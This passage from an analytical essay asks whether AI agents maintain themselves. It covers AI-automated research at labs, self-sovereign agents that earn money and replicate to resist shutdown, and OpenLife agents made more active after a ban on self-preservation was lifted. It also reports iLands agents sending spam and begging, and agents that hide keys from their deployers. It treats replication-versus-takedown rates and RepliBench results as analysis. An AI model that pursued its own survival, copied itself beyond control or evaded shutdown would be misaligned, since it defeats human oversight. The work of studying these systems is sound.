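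People also supply most of the rest of SEAL. They wrote the passages, the questions and answers, the training program and the request to list implications. In *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), the model replaces that request with its own instructions for producing self-edits, but the passages still come from SQuAD.

Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could also write its own test questions while the passage is in its context. That would bring the evaluator into the loop, which none of the scaffolding systems did. But they also criticize earlier methods in which a model rewards itself, arguing that its own judgement limits how far it can improve. A model that misread a passage might write a misleading lesson and then a test that rewarded learning it. The outside answers help guard against this because they don't depend on the model, which is also why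 they keep the loop open.

SEAL also starts with a finished model. In every experiment, it slightly adjusted weights that Alibaba or Meta had already trained. Zweiger and colleagues hope that a later system could write fresh text for training new models from scratch, and that agents could update their weights after each interaction, but they have not built either.

### How much of AI development AI now does

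The companies that train large models from scratch now use their existing models for much of the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure counts lines in production that Anthropic could trace to Claude. It probably understates Claude's share of the code a little, because it misses some of what Claude wrote and treats automatically generated files as code Claude didn't write. It is a poor measure of contribution, since a thousand routine lines can matter less than one decision about what to build.

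Some of this work is maintenance. A routine upgrade at Anthropic once began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text and access to the computing cluster, and within about two hours Claude had found the debugging setting responsible and confirmed a fix. In April 2026, under an engineer's supervision, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. These cases come closer to organizational closure than a benchmark score does, because a model was repairing part of the system that produces models.

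Claude is weaker at deciding what to do. In one test, Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had chosen a poor next step and asked Claude models what they would have done. A second Claude, which could see how the session turned out, rated the best model's suggestion above the researcher's choice in 64% of cases. In another 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time. Anthropic concludes that large gaps remain in Claude's judgement about goals.

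Anthropic later tried to measure its whole research process. In September 2026 it published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, with an index based on a scale by the research group Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. It had not reached AL5 in any of the work measured.

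OpenAI made a similar claim that month in *Research acceleration* (2026), announcing that it now had an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Yet people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still set research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

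These figures come from the two companies that sell the models, and in some cases a model also did the grading. In November, the evaluation group METR provided an outside check, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI, which mainly assisted researchers who remained in control.

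METR had access to internal data and staff, so its assessment deserves more weight than the companies' own announcements. But readers cannot fully check it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own (response reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

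### Whether training a successor closes the loop

Anthropic expects that models may eventually need no such help. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quotes the company as writing that "each new version of Claude could be built by the version before it". Suppose that happened, and let Wₙ be the weights of one version, D the training data and H the computers. Then

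Wₙ₊₁ = T(Wₙ, D, H),

where T is the training process. As with self-edited scaffolding, the versions form a chain, and a circle appears only among the kinds of part.

Model weights help write the training code, which in turn helps produce model weights. Each stays unchanged while it helps produce the other. With the data and computers as external constraints, the two seem to meet Montévil and Mossio's definition of closure. At Anthropic this dependence already partly exists, since Claude writes most of the merged code.

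Suppose the toy agent's model runs its own training, so the training step also needs the current weights. The algorithm still keeps all three steps if the training cluster is in the food set, and none if it is not. The new dependence makes the loop more circular, but the agent needs the cluster as much as before.

Human judgement can be included in the calculation in the same way. If the training step needs someone to decide what to train and whether the result is good enough, those decisions currently belong in the food set. An AI that reached AL5 throughout the process would make those decisions itself. This would greatly change who controls AI development and remove one important external constraint, but the physical constraints would remain.

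Claude's coding work contributes to new models even if people could do it instead. People wrote the code for the first Claude models and could presumably do so again, though more slowly. Similarly, some cells have two enzymes for the same reaction, and biologists don't conclude from this that neither helps maintain the cell. In Anthropic's June post, one employee reported not having written any code for about five months. If that became normal and engineers lost the skill, Anthropic's dependence on Claude would be harder to undo.

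The lack of precariousness is a more serious problem. If Anthropic stopped training models, there would be no new Claude models, but the existing weights would stay as they are.

### Agent, lineage and company

Anthropic also imagines that "future versions of Claude could be continuously improved by Claude itself". "Claude" can mean a particular set of weights, an agent that runs on them, or a series of models. Whether anything maintains *itself* depends on which of these we mean.

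An agent renews itself if it replaces or repairs its own parts and carries on. It would renew its weights if it noticed a weakness in its model, trained a better version and then ran on that version with its memory and scaffolding intact. SEAL demonstrates one step of this by showing that a model can write training material that improves its own weights. But researchers started the process and decided what counted as an improvement, and the model had no ongoing work to continue with the new weights.

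A model that builds its successor may gain nothing from doing so, and its developer may retire it as soon as the successor works. Reproduction of this kind is neither necessary nor sufficient for self-maintenance. A mule cannot reproduce, yet it heals its wounds and replaces its cells. A virus has descendants but does not maintain itself between infections. Even if each Claude built the next without human help, it would not follow that any one Claude kept itself in existence.

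The current process is best described as a company making models with the help of earlier models. In CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop, some experts saw the use of AI in research as a mundane extension of existing software tools. On that view, Anthropic uses Claude to help make new Claude models much as a machine shop uses its lathes to make parts for new lathes. Other experts thought that highly automated research could accelerate dramatically and produce systems that pose extreme risks. The machine-shop comparison weakens when the tool does most of a task from a general instruction, and it would fail if the tool also decided what to make.

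The company is in some ways the strongest candidate for closure. It replaces outdated models, repairs its training code and hires people when others leave, and it would fall apart if this work stopped. Its models help to write the code for the next model and to earn the money that pays for it. But many of these links are too indirect for strict closure, as with the car factory and its suppliers. The company also includes thousands of people who maintain their own bodies and could work elsewhere.

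None of this would give an Automaton or an OpenClaw agent closure of its own. Such an agent may run on the same weights as the agents that repair training jobs at Anthropic, but it takes no part in those repairs and has no influence over the next model. Even if Claude built every later Claude without human help, the Automaton would still be a customer that pays for each request and gets new weights when the provider changes the model.

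## Agents that pay for servers and copy themselves

An agent that buys its model's replies and its server time usually gets the money from a person, and it stops when that person stops paying. An agent that earned enough would no longer need that person, and if it also ran copies of itself on other machines, switching off one server would not stop it. Developers of such agents tend to call this survival. Whether earning or copying also brings an agent closer to closure depends on which of the agent's parts the money or copies help to make or maintain.

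### What would make an agent self-sovereign

In April 2026, Wenjie Qu and three colleagues defined an agent of this kind in *Self-Sovereign Agent*. It is a lasting AI system that obtains the resources for its own operation, and that plans and acts through digital interfaces without needing people to take part. They break this down into four properties:

- Operational independence: it can use tools, run programs and deal with online services without anyone supervising it in real time.
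- Resource autonomy: it can obtain and spend enough money or computing credit to keep running without a fixed sponsor.
- Persistence: it can move, copy or restart itself on other computers, so that no single person or company can easily shut it down.
- Adaptive capability: it can change its behaviour, tools or strategy when conditions change.

They then arrange these properties in four levels, each of which adds to the one before:

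| Level | What the agent can do | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out long tasks with accounts and computers that a sponsor provides | The sponsor ends the program or cancels its accounts |
| 2. Economically self-sustained | Hold money and earn at least as much as it spends | Someone shuts down its host or account, however much money it has |
| 3. Replication-persistent | Start copies on new machines and pass on its keys, memory and instructions | People remove copies faster than new ones start |
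| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Test and install changes to its own code and strategy | People find countermeasures to which it cannot adapt |

Agents could gain these abilities in a different order. For example, the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents could rewrite their own code while researchers paid all the bills.

The definition concerns independence from any particular sponsor or supplier. A level 4 agent could leave a hosting company that raised its prices, but it would have to find another, and it would still run on weights that somebody else had trained. Its developer could also have chosen its top-level goal. Qu and colleagues analyze only agents of this kind, with goals such as making money or lasting as long as possible.

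### Whether an agent can cover its costs

To reach level 2, an agent has to break even. Over some period, such as a week, its expected revenue E[R] must at least equal its operating cost:

E[R] ≥ C_op = C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry.

C_inf is the cost of running the model, C_tool the cost of other online services, and C_cloud the cost of the server and storage. C_tx covers the fees on cryptocurrency payments, and C_retry covers the cost of failed attempts.

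Qu and colleagues do not fill in the formula, but they cite two figures that fit into it. One developer reported that an agent had published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. The company MiniMax reported that an agent could run on its M2.5 model for about a dollar an hour in some configurations. If the blogging agent had run all week at that price, the model would have cost

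168 hours × $1 = $168,

leaving $32 for tools, the server and transaction fees. Failed attempts need no separate entry here, because the hourly price already covers any wasted hours. A 16% fall in income would wipe out the $32 even if everything else were free. On the other hand, if the agent could do the same work in half the time, it would have $116 left.

This budget combines figures from two unrelated systems, both reported by people with something to promote. On these figures, breaking even is not absurd, but a small change in price or efficiency could decide whether an agent makes or loses money.

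An agent that breaks even on average can still run out of money. Suppose it made one $800 sale every four weeks instead of earning $200 a week. Its average income would be the same, but its $300 reserve would pay for the model for less than two weeks, so it would probably run out before the first sale. Qu and colleagues therefore include a reserve in their design. They also argue that an agent could sustain itself on intermittent profits in a narrow line of work. This is plausible because sitting idle until more money comes in does not damage the agent.

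Qu and colleagues cite the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance projects such as 3D animation and architectural design, as evidence that agents still struggle to earn money. In 2025, a leading agent succeeded at 2.5% of the projects. Models have improved a great deal since then, so that figure doesn't describe the agents of late 2026. It also doesn't account for cost, and Qu and colleagues point out that no comprehensive benchmark measures revenue and cost together. More recent evidence comes from agents that have had to find customers.

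### OpenLife

Masumori and colleagues had run six agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks by mid-June 2026, and the project was still going when they wrote about it. They gave each agent a budget but no tasks, to see whether the agent could keep itself running. Two agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6, two used Gemini 3.1 Pro, one used GPT-5.4, and one used Gemma 4, an open model that ran locally.

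Each agent's memory has three layers. The bottom layer is a graph of short statements joined by labelled links such as "caused" or "came before". A language model determines whether to link two statements, and how strongly, based on their meaning rather than how often they occurred together. The middle layer contains lessons about which actions led to which outcomes and what causes what. The top layer is a few short files in which the agent describes who it is and how it should act.

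After about ten weeks, the first agent, sami, had built a graph with 2,690 connected statements and 10,210 links. In a 12-question test, answers based on the graph scored 2.53 out of 3 for relevance, compared with 2.36 when the model read an index of the whole memory. That difference is too small to mean much with so few questions. But the graph method used about 720 tokens per question, compared with about 20,000 for the index, which matters to an agent that pays for every token.

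Early in the project, sami nearly used up its budget because a timer woke it every five minutes, day and night. Each waking cost a few cents, and most of the day's money went on waking only to go back to sleep. The researchers lengthened the interval. The agent then chose its name and rewrote its identity file as a message to the next self to wake. Later, the researchers let the agents set the interval themselves, so an agent could save money by waking less often. This gave the agents some real control over their own upkeep, although people fixed the original problem.

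Each agent's balance started at $600 and fell with every call to a model, and the researchers defined an empty balance as death. No agent earned enough to keep going before it had spent the $600. On 9 May the researchers introduced an allowance of $15 a day, so the agents did not die as the design had specified.

Masumori and colleagues give two reasons for the failure. The agents' programs were not yet good enough at sustained work that nobody had assigned, and the internet offers agents very few ways to earn money because websites ask for phone numbers and set tests meant to keep software out. The agents posted in bulk at first and got little response. They later wrote less and concentrated on things only they could write.

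Around day 79, sami collected its essays into a short book, *Living AI: 20 Essays*, and put it on sale. On day 85 a stranger bought a copy for $5, which equaled eight hours of the allowance. This was the first money any of the agents had earned outside a task from the researchers.

People also did much of the maintenance. The researchers opened accounts, repaired failures and made changes the agents asked for. They also added processes, sensors and tools throughout the run. One process could write a missing script, or ask a person for help with something it could not build. A seventh agent, kei, changed code and settings under human supervision. Masumori and colleagues argue that this help was part of their method, because they wanted to find out what such agents need by building it. That is reasonable, but the help makes it hard to say how long any of the agents would have run without it.

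### The instruction that the researchers removed

The standard OpenClaw instructions described each agent as a personal assistant with no goals of its own and included the rule "do not pursue self-preservation, replication, resource acquisition, or power-seeking". In late April, Masumori and colleagues removed this text and told the agents that they were artificial life living in the real world. The researchers also changed the labels "Assistant" and "User" to "Self" and "Other" in the transcripts the agents read.

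The researchers examined about 10,500 messages on Discord, the chat service the agents used, and counted a message as spontaneous if nobody had written in the previous 15 minutes. Spontaneous messages were rare before the change but rose steeply after it, and their share stayed high even when the daily allowance reduced the total number of messages.

The new instructions may have produced this behavior, rather than a drive to survive that emerged once the agents had something to lose. The researchers had just told the agents to stop thinking of themselves as assistants and had lifted a ban on self-preservation. They also made other changes during the run and had no comparison group that kept the old instructions. They acknowledge that they cannot separate what emerged from what the new wording produced. The agents could also find descriptions of the project online, and several discussed the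 research.

The confound affects claims about the agents' motives much more than claims about their earning, because the agents could not pay for their own survival even with instructions that favoured it. Masumori and colleagues conclude that a model that is good at solving problems it is given is markedly worse at finding the problems it must solve to keep going. The six agents had plenty of behavioural autonomy in their writing, music and conversations, but little in earning money, the one activity their survival depended on.

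Masumori and colleagues regard the memory graph and the self-written rules as partial steps towards closure, but "claim neither closure nor autopoiesis". Their caution fits the record, since the agents produced their memory and identity files and contributed to their scaffolding, but the researchers and several companies supplied the rest.

### Agents looking for customers

Businesses have made similar attempts with far more agents, but their claims are harder to check. Conway Research says the Automaton can survive only by doing honest work. Under its documented rules, the agent must not spam or deceive people, and must not harm them even to survive. However, the documentation also lists a command that lets the creator add money to the agent's balance. The fact that an Automaton has run for months therefore does not show whether it earned its money or received it from its creator.

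Schneier (2026) published an email in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* whose sender claimed to be an independent copy of Claude. The sender said it had a server, a cryptocurrency wallet holding $4.75, a limited budget for model calls and 24 hours to bring the wallet up to $10. If the story is true, somebody had supplied everything the agent needed to operate, and it had to provide only the remaining $5.25.

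The largest trial so far is iLands, a platform whose agents go into "Deep Rest" when their credit runs out. The start-up PawLogic opened it to the public in late July 2026. According to PawLogic's *iLands launches* (2026), agents keep their memories and earnings from one job to the next, hire each other and sell services to people. They change their notes, skills and plans, but not the weights of the models they run on. During a three-week trial, a group of agents called Sanctuary pooled credit to rescue members that were about to run out. When the platform limited daily transfers, the group kept a record of debts instead. PawLogic says that nobody scripted any of this, but it has a product to sell, and outsiders cannot check the claim.

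The founder, Kaixin Tang, published figures in a post that the journalist Ernie Smith (2026) reproduced on 10 September. The platform had more than 27,000 agents. Its unit of credit, also called a token, was worth about a tenth of a cent of computing. New agents started with 3,000 to 10,000 tokens and spent an average of 230 a day. At that rate, an agent used about 23 cents of computing a day, and its starting credit would last 13 to 43 days.

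Only 173 agents, about 0.6%, were in Deep Rest. This is weak evidence that the others were supporting themselves, because the platform had been open for only about six weeks and was growing quickly, so many agents must still have been running on their starting credit. Tang also wrote that the company was covering a lot of the cost.

Inc. Russia, summarizing an article in *Nature*, later reported Tang's estimate that users bought about 80% of the agents' tokens. The estimate does not show how much of the remaining 20% the agents earned. Some of it may have come from other agents, and when one agent hires another, no new money comes in to pay for computing. At 23 cents a day each, the 27,000 agents used about $6,200 worth of computing daily, which somebody outside the platform had to pay for.

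Agents sent bulk emails to find outside customers. *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) lists some of their offers, including a $20 fact-check, descriptions of street-view images and an explanation of what an AI agent is. The philosopher Jeff Sebo estimated that he received about 40 emails in a week, most of which asked for money or offered paid work. Tang told him that a review had found no instruction from the platform and no human direction behind the emails. Even if that is correct, PawLogic had set the prices and starting balances, and had decided that an agent without credit would stop.

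Individual results are mixed, and most come from interested parties:

| Agent | Result | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| The author of Bronsdon's article | $8 for two versions | The buyer |
| Pip | An offer of a $20 job, then $50 from someone else | iLands |
| Yun | No orders in 26 days | The agent, in an email |
| Wren | No earnings by 29 September | The agent, in its log |

Pip's case comes from Newmoney's *Πράκτορες AI αναζητούν εργασία*. Both offers followed a philosopher's public post about an email from Pip, and the $50 paid for a description of what it is like to be an AI agent. In *AI Has Learned to Panhandle*, Tangermann (2026) quotes the email from Yun, whose profile picture looked like a child. Dagens PS reported that Wren asked a local newspaper to pay $75 for a 700-word article and noted in its log that it had resources for five more days.

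An agent needs little money to keep running. If it kept the whole price of a $20 job, it could run for about 87 days at the average rate. But most of the known sales, including sami's book, were writing about life as an AI agent. People may have bought these pieces for their novelty, which will be worth less as more agents try to sell it. By early October the company counted more than 89,000 agents. The market for research help looks no better. Mint's *AI bots are flooding researchers with requests for data, money and collaboration* (2026) reported that iLands' co-founder knew of no partnership between an agent and a research scientist.

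These cases leave open whether agents can support themselves, because reporters notice agents that beg and might overlook one that quietly sold good software. But neither OpenLife nor iLands has documented an agent that covered its full costs for a sustained period.

### Earning is more like feeding

Money is more like food than like an enzyme, because the agent uses it up. In Montévil and Mossio's terms, it is material that passes through the system, and a system can get its material from anywhere and still be closed. A zoo lion does nothing to earn its meat and would die if its keepers stopped feeding it, but it is as closed as a wild lion because its own body turns the meat into muscle, blood and enzymes.

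The $15 allowance therefore counts less against the OpenLife agents than it might seem to. Becoming a bestselling author would have made sami independent of the researchers, but it still would not have made its own weights or host. A lion turns food into part of its body through its own chemistry, whereas the agent uses money to buy working servers and finished replies.

A defender can answer that income would at least make the host depend on the agent's files. The agent's notes and scaffolding already depend on the host, which runs them. If the notes helped the agent write books, and the books paid for the host, then the host would depend on the notes too. An agent that used its writing to pay for its host might stop running if it lost the notes that made its writing sell.

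This would be a real step towards closure, but a link that runs through customers and companies may be too indirect to count as strict closure. In OpenLife, the link was one $5 sale.

### Copies that start faster than people remove them

At level 3 an agent no longer depends on one host. Qu and colleagues express the condition for lasting this way as

λ_spawn > λ_takedown,

where λ_spawn is the rate at which new working copies start and λ_takedown is the rate at which people or companies remove them. If both rates apply to each copy and stay constant, the expected number of copies after time t is

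N(t) = N(0) × e^((λ_spawn − λ_takedown)t).

The number grows on average if the condition holds, but a particular family of copies can still die out. Suppose each copy starts another every two weeks on average and lasts four weeks on average. The rates are then 0.5 and 0.25 a week, so the expected number grows. In the standard mathematical model of such a process, a family that begins with one copy has a chance of

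0.25/0.5 = 50%

of eventually disappearing, because someone may remove the first copies before they have multiplied. A family that begins with five copies has a chance of only about 3%.

These calculations assume that copies disappear independently. That is doubtful if they all call the same company's model, because the company could stop every copy at once by blocking their accounts, even if the copies run on a hundred different servers. An agent could reduce this risk by using models from several companies or an open model that it runs itself.

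Copies also need money. Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements. Each copy can have its own wallet, all the copies can share one with the developer, or each can keep its own and pay part of its surplus to the developer. A shared wallet lets successful copies support unsuccessful ones, but the developer can stop them all by emptying it. They expect arrangements that pay the developer to appear first, since the developer has a reason to build them.

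In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a test of whether models can make such copies. Its 86 tasks, divided into 20 groups, cover obtaining resources and model weights, starting copies on other computers and keeping them running. With ten attempts at each task, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% in 15 groups, and in nine when the institute counted only the hardest versions of the tasks. The models had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last. The institute concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication, but were improving rapidly.

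The test measured abilities separately and did not require a model to complete the whole process. An agent with an 80% chance of success at each of four independent stages would complete all four only about 41% of the time. The models tested are now old, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. But identity checks were still an obstacle a year later, when the OpenLife agents needed people to open accounts for them.

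Some projects have tried to remove this obstacle. According to Conway Research, a successful Automaton rents another virtual machine, funds a new wallet and writes the first instruction for a "child", which must then earn enough to support itself. The machines run on Conway's own cloud service, which requires payment but not a human account. The documentation describes how children are supposed to work, but does not report how many exist or whether any has supported itself.

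*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) describes an older project, Spore.fun, launched in 2024, whose agents have their own wallets and social media accounts. The agents produce successors and issue cryptocurrencies to pay for their operation. They run in protected areas of a processor, which can keep an agent's keys secret even from the person who deployed it. The paper cites a study in which some agents survived market pressure, others died out, and descendants came to behave differently from one another.

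This is better evidence of reproduction than a design document, though it is second-hand and comes from a paper that is mostly a fictional legal standard set in 2035. It is weaker evidence that the agents can support themselves. Qu and colleagues point out that most projects of this kind rely on a single source of income, typically a "meme coin" (a cryptocurrency that people buy as a joke or a gamble), so a change in a platform's policy could end them.

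OpenLife's agents designed a copying scheme called Escape Pod to rescue an agent whose host has stopped running. The group must agree that the host is down before an encrypted copy of the agent may move to another machine. Copying for rescue is closer to self-maintenance than copying to produce child agents, though Masumori and colleagues report no case in which an agent moved this way.

### When copying is maintenance

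Closure and reproduction are separate properties. A mule is a closed system that does not reproduce, while a chain letter can spread to thousands of people without being closed, because its readers supply the paper and do all the copying. Most of what an Automaton needs to produce a child also comes from outside it.

In software, the same copying operation can serve as reproduction or maintenance. If an agent copies its files to a new server and both versions keep running, it has reproduced. If it copies them because the old server is about to close, and only the new version continues, it has replaced its host and kept its files. Whether copying counts as maintenance therefore depends on what would have happened without it.

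In the earlier calculation, the toy agent's memory and rewriting steps both depended on the weights, the host and existing scaffolding, and neither step remained when the weights were missing from the food set.

Suppose the agent runs an open model and can copy its own weights. This adds a step that turns blank storage into another copy of the weights. The existing weights act as a catalyst because the step reads them without using them up. The step also needs the scaffolding and the host.

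| Taken as given | Steps | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Data, host | Memory, rewriting | Nothing |
| Data, host, blank storage | Memory, rewriting, copying | All three steps |
| Data, blank storage | Memory, rewriting, copying | Nothing |

In the middle row, the agent never trained its weights, but it can preserve them by copying the file, much as a cell preserves its genes by copying and repairing what it inherited. The objection that an agent did not make its weights is therefore somewhat weaker if the agent reliably copies the file to a new disk before the old one fails.

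This argument doesn't apply to agents that call Claude or GPT through a company's service, including an Automaton that uses those models, because they have no access to the weights and so cannot copy them. Copying also leaves weights unchanged, so it cannot update what the model knows. And an agent that makes ten copies in an afternoon has probably maintained nothing, since the original file would have lasted for years anyway.

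The last row shows why even useful copying is not enough. If the agent has to supply its own host, the algorithm again removes every step, no matter how many copies the agent could have made. Each copy needs a machine, which is the only item on this list that the agent cannot produce, so making more copies increases that need.

Reproduction can also make it harder for an agent to maintain itself, because an Automaton that funds a child has less money left for its own server. Conway Research describes a channel through which parent and child can exchange messages, but no arrangement for the child to repair its parent or pay its bills. A family of Automatons might last for years even if every agent in it eventually ran out of money. Qu and colleagues accept this at level 3, where the family persists and any single copy is expendable. The agents in Sanctuary instead spent their credit on keeping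 existing members running. If PawLogic's account is accurate, they did more to maintain one another than an Automaton does by having a child, though the tokens they used came mostly from people.

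## Dependence on human-run power and hardware

Someone has to build every server that an agent and its copies run on, supply it with power, cool it and replace the parts that fail. Written out in full, the argument from this dependence has five steps:

1. A language-model agent runs only while it has working chips, electricity, cooling and repairs.
2. Agents produce none of these. People and companies do.
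3. So what maintains an agent lies outside it.
4. A system has constitutive autonomy only if it maintains itself.
5. So no language-model agent has constitutive autonomy.

Nobody disputes step 1, and step 2 fits every agent described so far, including those in OpenLife, whose failures Masumori and colleagues had to repair. Step 3 is slightly too strong, because Dalek rebuilt some of its own deleted software, but most of what maintains an agent lies outside it. Step 4 is the problem, because it does not specify how much of its own maintenance a system must do. Dalek may qualify if doing some of it is enough, while requiring a system to do all of it would exclude every organism.

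*Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells* (2016) sets a demanding standard for autonomy. It describes biological autonomy as going "all the way down" because organisms continually synthesize their own bodies, whereas machines only extend the autonomy of their designers. However, many organisms get some of their working parts from other organisms.

### Organisms that cannot live alone

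Bich (2019) argues in *The problem of functional boundaries in prebiotic and inter-biological systems* that closure does not mean self-sufficiency. A closed system determines some of the conditions of its own existence, but it need not determine all of them. Kepa Ruiz-Mirazo makes a similar point in IAS-Research's *Abstracts IAS IHPST Workshop* (2014): "Autonomy does not mean independence." An organism can therefore have closure and still depend on others. No animal can make vitamin B12, which some of its enzymes need, and a tapeworm has no gut and absorbs food that its host has already digested.

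Bich distinguishes two ways in which organisms depend on each other. In the first, they exchange materials. The bacteria that live inside aphids' cells, for example, supply amino acids that are scarce in plant sap and receive other nutrients in return. This raises no problem for closure, because each partner processes what it gets with its own enzymes. In the second, one organism controls processes inside another. Bacteria in a biofilm can pass each other enzymes. The crustacean *Cymothoa exigua* cuts off the blood supply to a fish's tongue until the tongue drops off, then attaches itself to the stump and does the tongue's job. Bich thinks that in such cases the network of mutual control extends across two organisms, but each can still be closed by itself.

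The fish did not make its new tongue, but it made its gills, muscles and blood. The tapeworm builds its own body from its host's food. Mitochondria, the structures that supply most of the energy in our cells, are a harder case. They descend from free-living bacteria, but human mitochondria now carry genes for only 13 proteins and import about a thousand others from the rest of the cell. Biologists usually treat them as parts of the cell rather than as organisms. An agent makes even less of its physical equipment than a mitochondrion does, since it changes what its disks store but makes no part of the disks themselves.

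A defender of the agents can get more help from one of Bich's hypothetical cases, about the origin of life. In it, two catalysts help to make each other but have no membrane to keep them together. They would drift apart in open water, but tiny pores in a rock could hold them close enough to keep reacting. Although the catalysts have no influence on how the pores form, Bich still counts them as closed, but more dependent on outside conditions than a modern cell is. By the same reasoning, an agent's memory and scaffolding could be closed even though they did nothing to make the server they depend on.

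However, a pore lasts for ages without maintenance and does only one job, while the catalysts inside it carry out the reactions. A server needs regular upkeep and carries out everything the agent does.

The defender also needs Bich's version of closure rather than Rosen's. According to *Life as Plasmas* (2026), Rosen requires a system to synthesize internally every efficient cause it needs. Catalysts that rely on a rock pore would fail this test if the pore counts as an efficient cause. Animals might fail it too, because some of their enzymes have working parts that come from bacteria, and a standard that excludes animals is little use for excluding agents.

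### Electricity is used up, processors are not

Electricity and chips, which Step 1 lists together, play different roles. A processor carries out billions of operations a second, and its circuits are the same after each one, so it easily meets Montévil and Mossio's definition of a constraint. Electricity is a resource, like the sugar a cell consumes, because it arrives as usable energy and leaves as heat.

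| What an agent needs | What happens to it as the agent runs | Role | Who replaces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Turns into heat | Resource | Power companies |
| Cold air or water | Warms up and carries the heat away | Resource | The data centre's cooling plant |
| Processors and memory chips | Keep the same structure, but eventually fail | Constraint | Chipmakers and technicians |
| Disks, fans, pumps and cables | Keep the same structure, but eventually fail | Constraint | Manufacturers and technicians |

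Dependence on the grid therefore adds little to the case against autonomy. It matters much more for controlling an agent, because people could cut off its electricity.

*Life as Plasmas* describes Stuart Kauffman's work-constraint cycle, in which constraints channel energy into work, and the work rebuilds the constraints. A cell's enzymes extract energy from sugar, and the cell spends some of that energy making more enzymes. A server running an AI agent turns nearly all its electricity into heat and uses none of it to rebuild its circuits. Heat and current slowly wear the circuits out, and people replace them.

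Servers still count as constraints rather than resources, even though a data centre uses them up over ten years much as an animal uses up food. Every constraint, including an enzyme, is used up over a long enough period. Closure depends on which constraints are responsible for replacing it.

*Closure of Constraints and the Individuation of Causal Systems in Biology* (El-Hani, Coutinho and Leite, 2025) calls a constraint "enabling" if it helps to produce another constraint and "dependent" if another helps to produce it. Every member of a closed set is both. An agent's processor is enabling, because the agent needs it to write anything. It is also dependent, but on equipment in a chip factory rather than on any part of the agent.

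### Buying a server

An agent that rents a new server and moves its files there before the old one fails has kept itself running. Does renting a server count as producing one?

The agent is more like a hermit crab than a cell. A hermit crab lives in an empty snail shell and moves to a larger one as it grows. Choosing a good shell helps keep the crab alive, but a snail made the shell. Likewise, the agent's payment determines which server it gets. Under Montévil and Mossio's idea of dependence, the payment would also have to give the server's circuits the features that make them work, which it does not do.

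An agent that built its own server would not necessarily be making part of itself. Bich classes birds' nests, spiders' webs and beavers' dams as constraints in an animal's environment, even though the animal builds them, and a server might likewise be only a shelter. But this comparison makes the agent look more complete than it is, because a bird outside its nest is still a living bird, whereas an agent without a server is a set of files.

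A defender can reply that cells also rely on ready-made parts. A cell often makes an enzyme by linking amino acids it has taken in, so perhaps it too is arranging what it finds. This reply has some force, since nothing living makes its own atoms. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) reports that von Neumann, in studying self-reproducing machines, pointed out that reproduction becomes trivial if the elementary parts are complex enough. It gives the example of a robot that "reproduces" by inserting a fuse into another robot that is complete except for the fuse.

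An agent that starts a copy of itself on a rented server is similar to that robot. Making something differs from plugging it in by degree, but here the difference is large. A cell builds enzymes with thousands of atoms from amino acids that have between 10 and 27, whereas the agent starts with a working computer.

### Whether hardware is the program's environment

Another reply to the dependence argument uses Schwitzgebel's suggestion that the self-maintaining system is a pattern of electrical activity and the hardware is its environment. A cell does not have to make the laws of physics that govern its reactions, so by analogy a program may not need to make the processor that runs it.

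Comparing an agent's hardware to the water around a bacterium is fairer than comparing it to the laws of physics. Hardware wears out and needs repair, while physical laws do not. El-Hani and colleagues define constraints as local and contingent causes, which describes a processor but not a law of nature. The water around a bacterium is also local and could have been absent.

A bacterium gets warmth and food from the surrounding water, but its own enzymes carry out its reactions. A program depends on the processor to carry out every step, including any step by which the program repairs itself. The program determines which steps the processor takes, so each constrains what the other does, but the program's instructions do not help to make or repair the processor.

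Programs can also move from one machine to another, which makes the hardware seem more like a habitat, except that an animal stays alive while it travels between habitats, whereas an agent does nothing until another processor starts it.

A more abstract version of the dispute concerns Turing machines, idealized computers that follow fixed rules to read and write symbols on a tape. *Conscious enactive computation* (Estrada, 2018) examines an "enactive" Turing machine proposed by the theorist Villalobos and concludes that it has behavioural but not constitutive autonomy. In Estrada's view, organisms determine themselves at many scales, from biochemistry upwards, while a thermostat and its house form a closed loop at only one. Estrada suggests that two layers of self-determining constraints could improve Villalobos's argument, and that the classic Turing machine already has them.

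Adding layers of software would not help a real agent much, because the equipment it runs on wears out and would depend on technicians as much as before. A Turing machine's tape and rules exist only in mathematics, so they never wear out and its description includes nothing to repair.

The agent therefore cannot be both organizationally closed and able to act, wherever its boundary is drawn. If it is only software, some of its files may form a closed set, but it cannot do anything without hardware. If it includes the hardware, it can act, but it depends on parts that it neither makes nor repairs.

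### Agents, companies and power stations together

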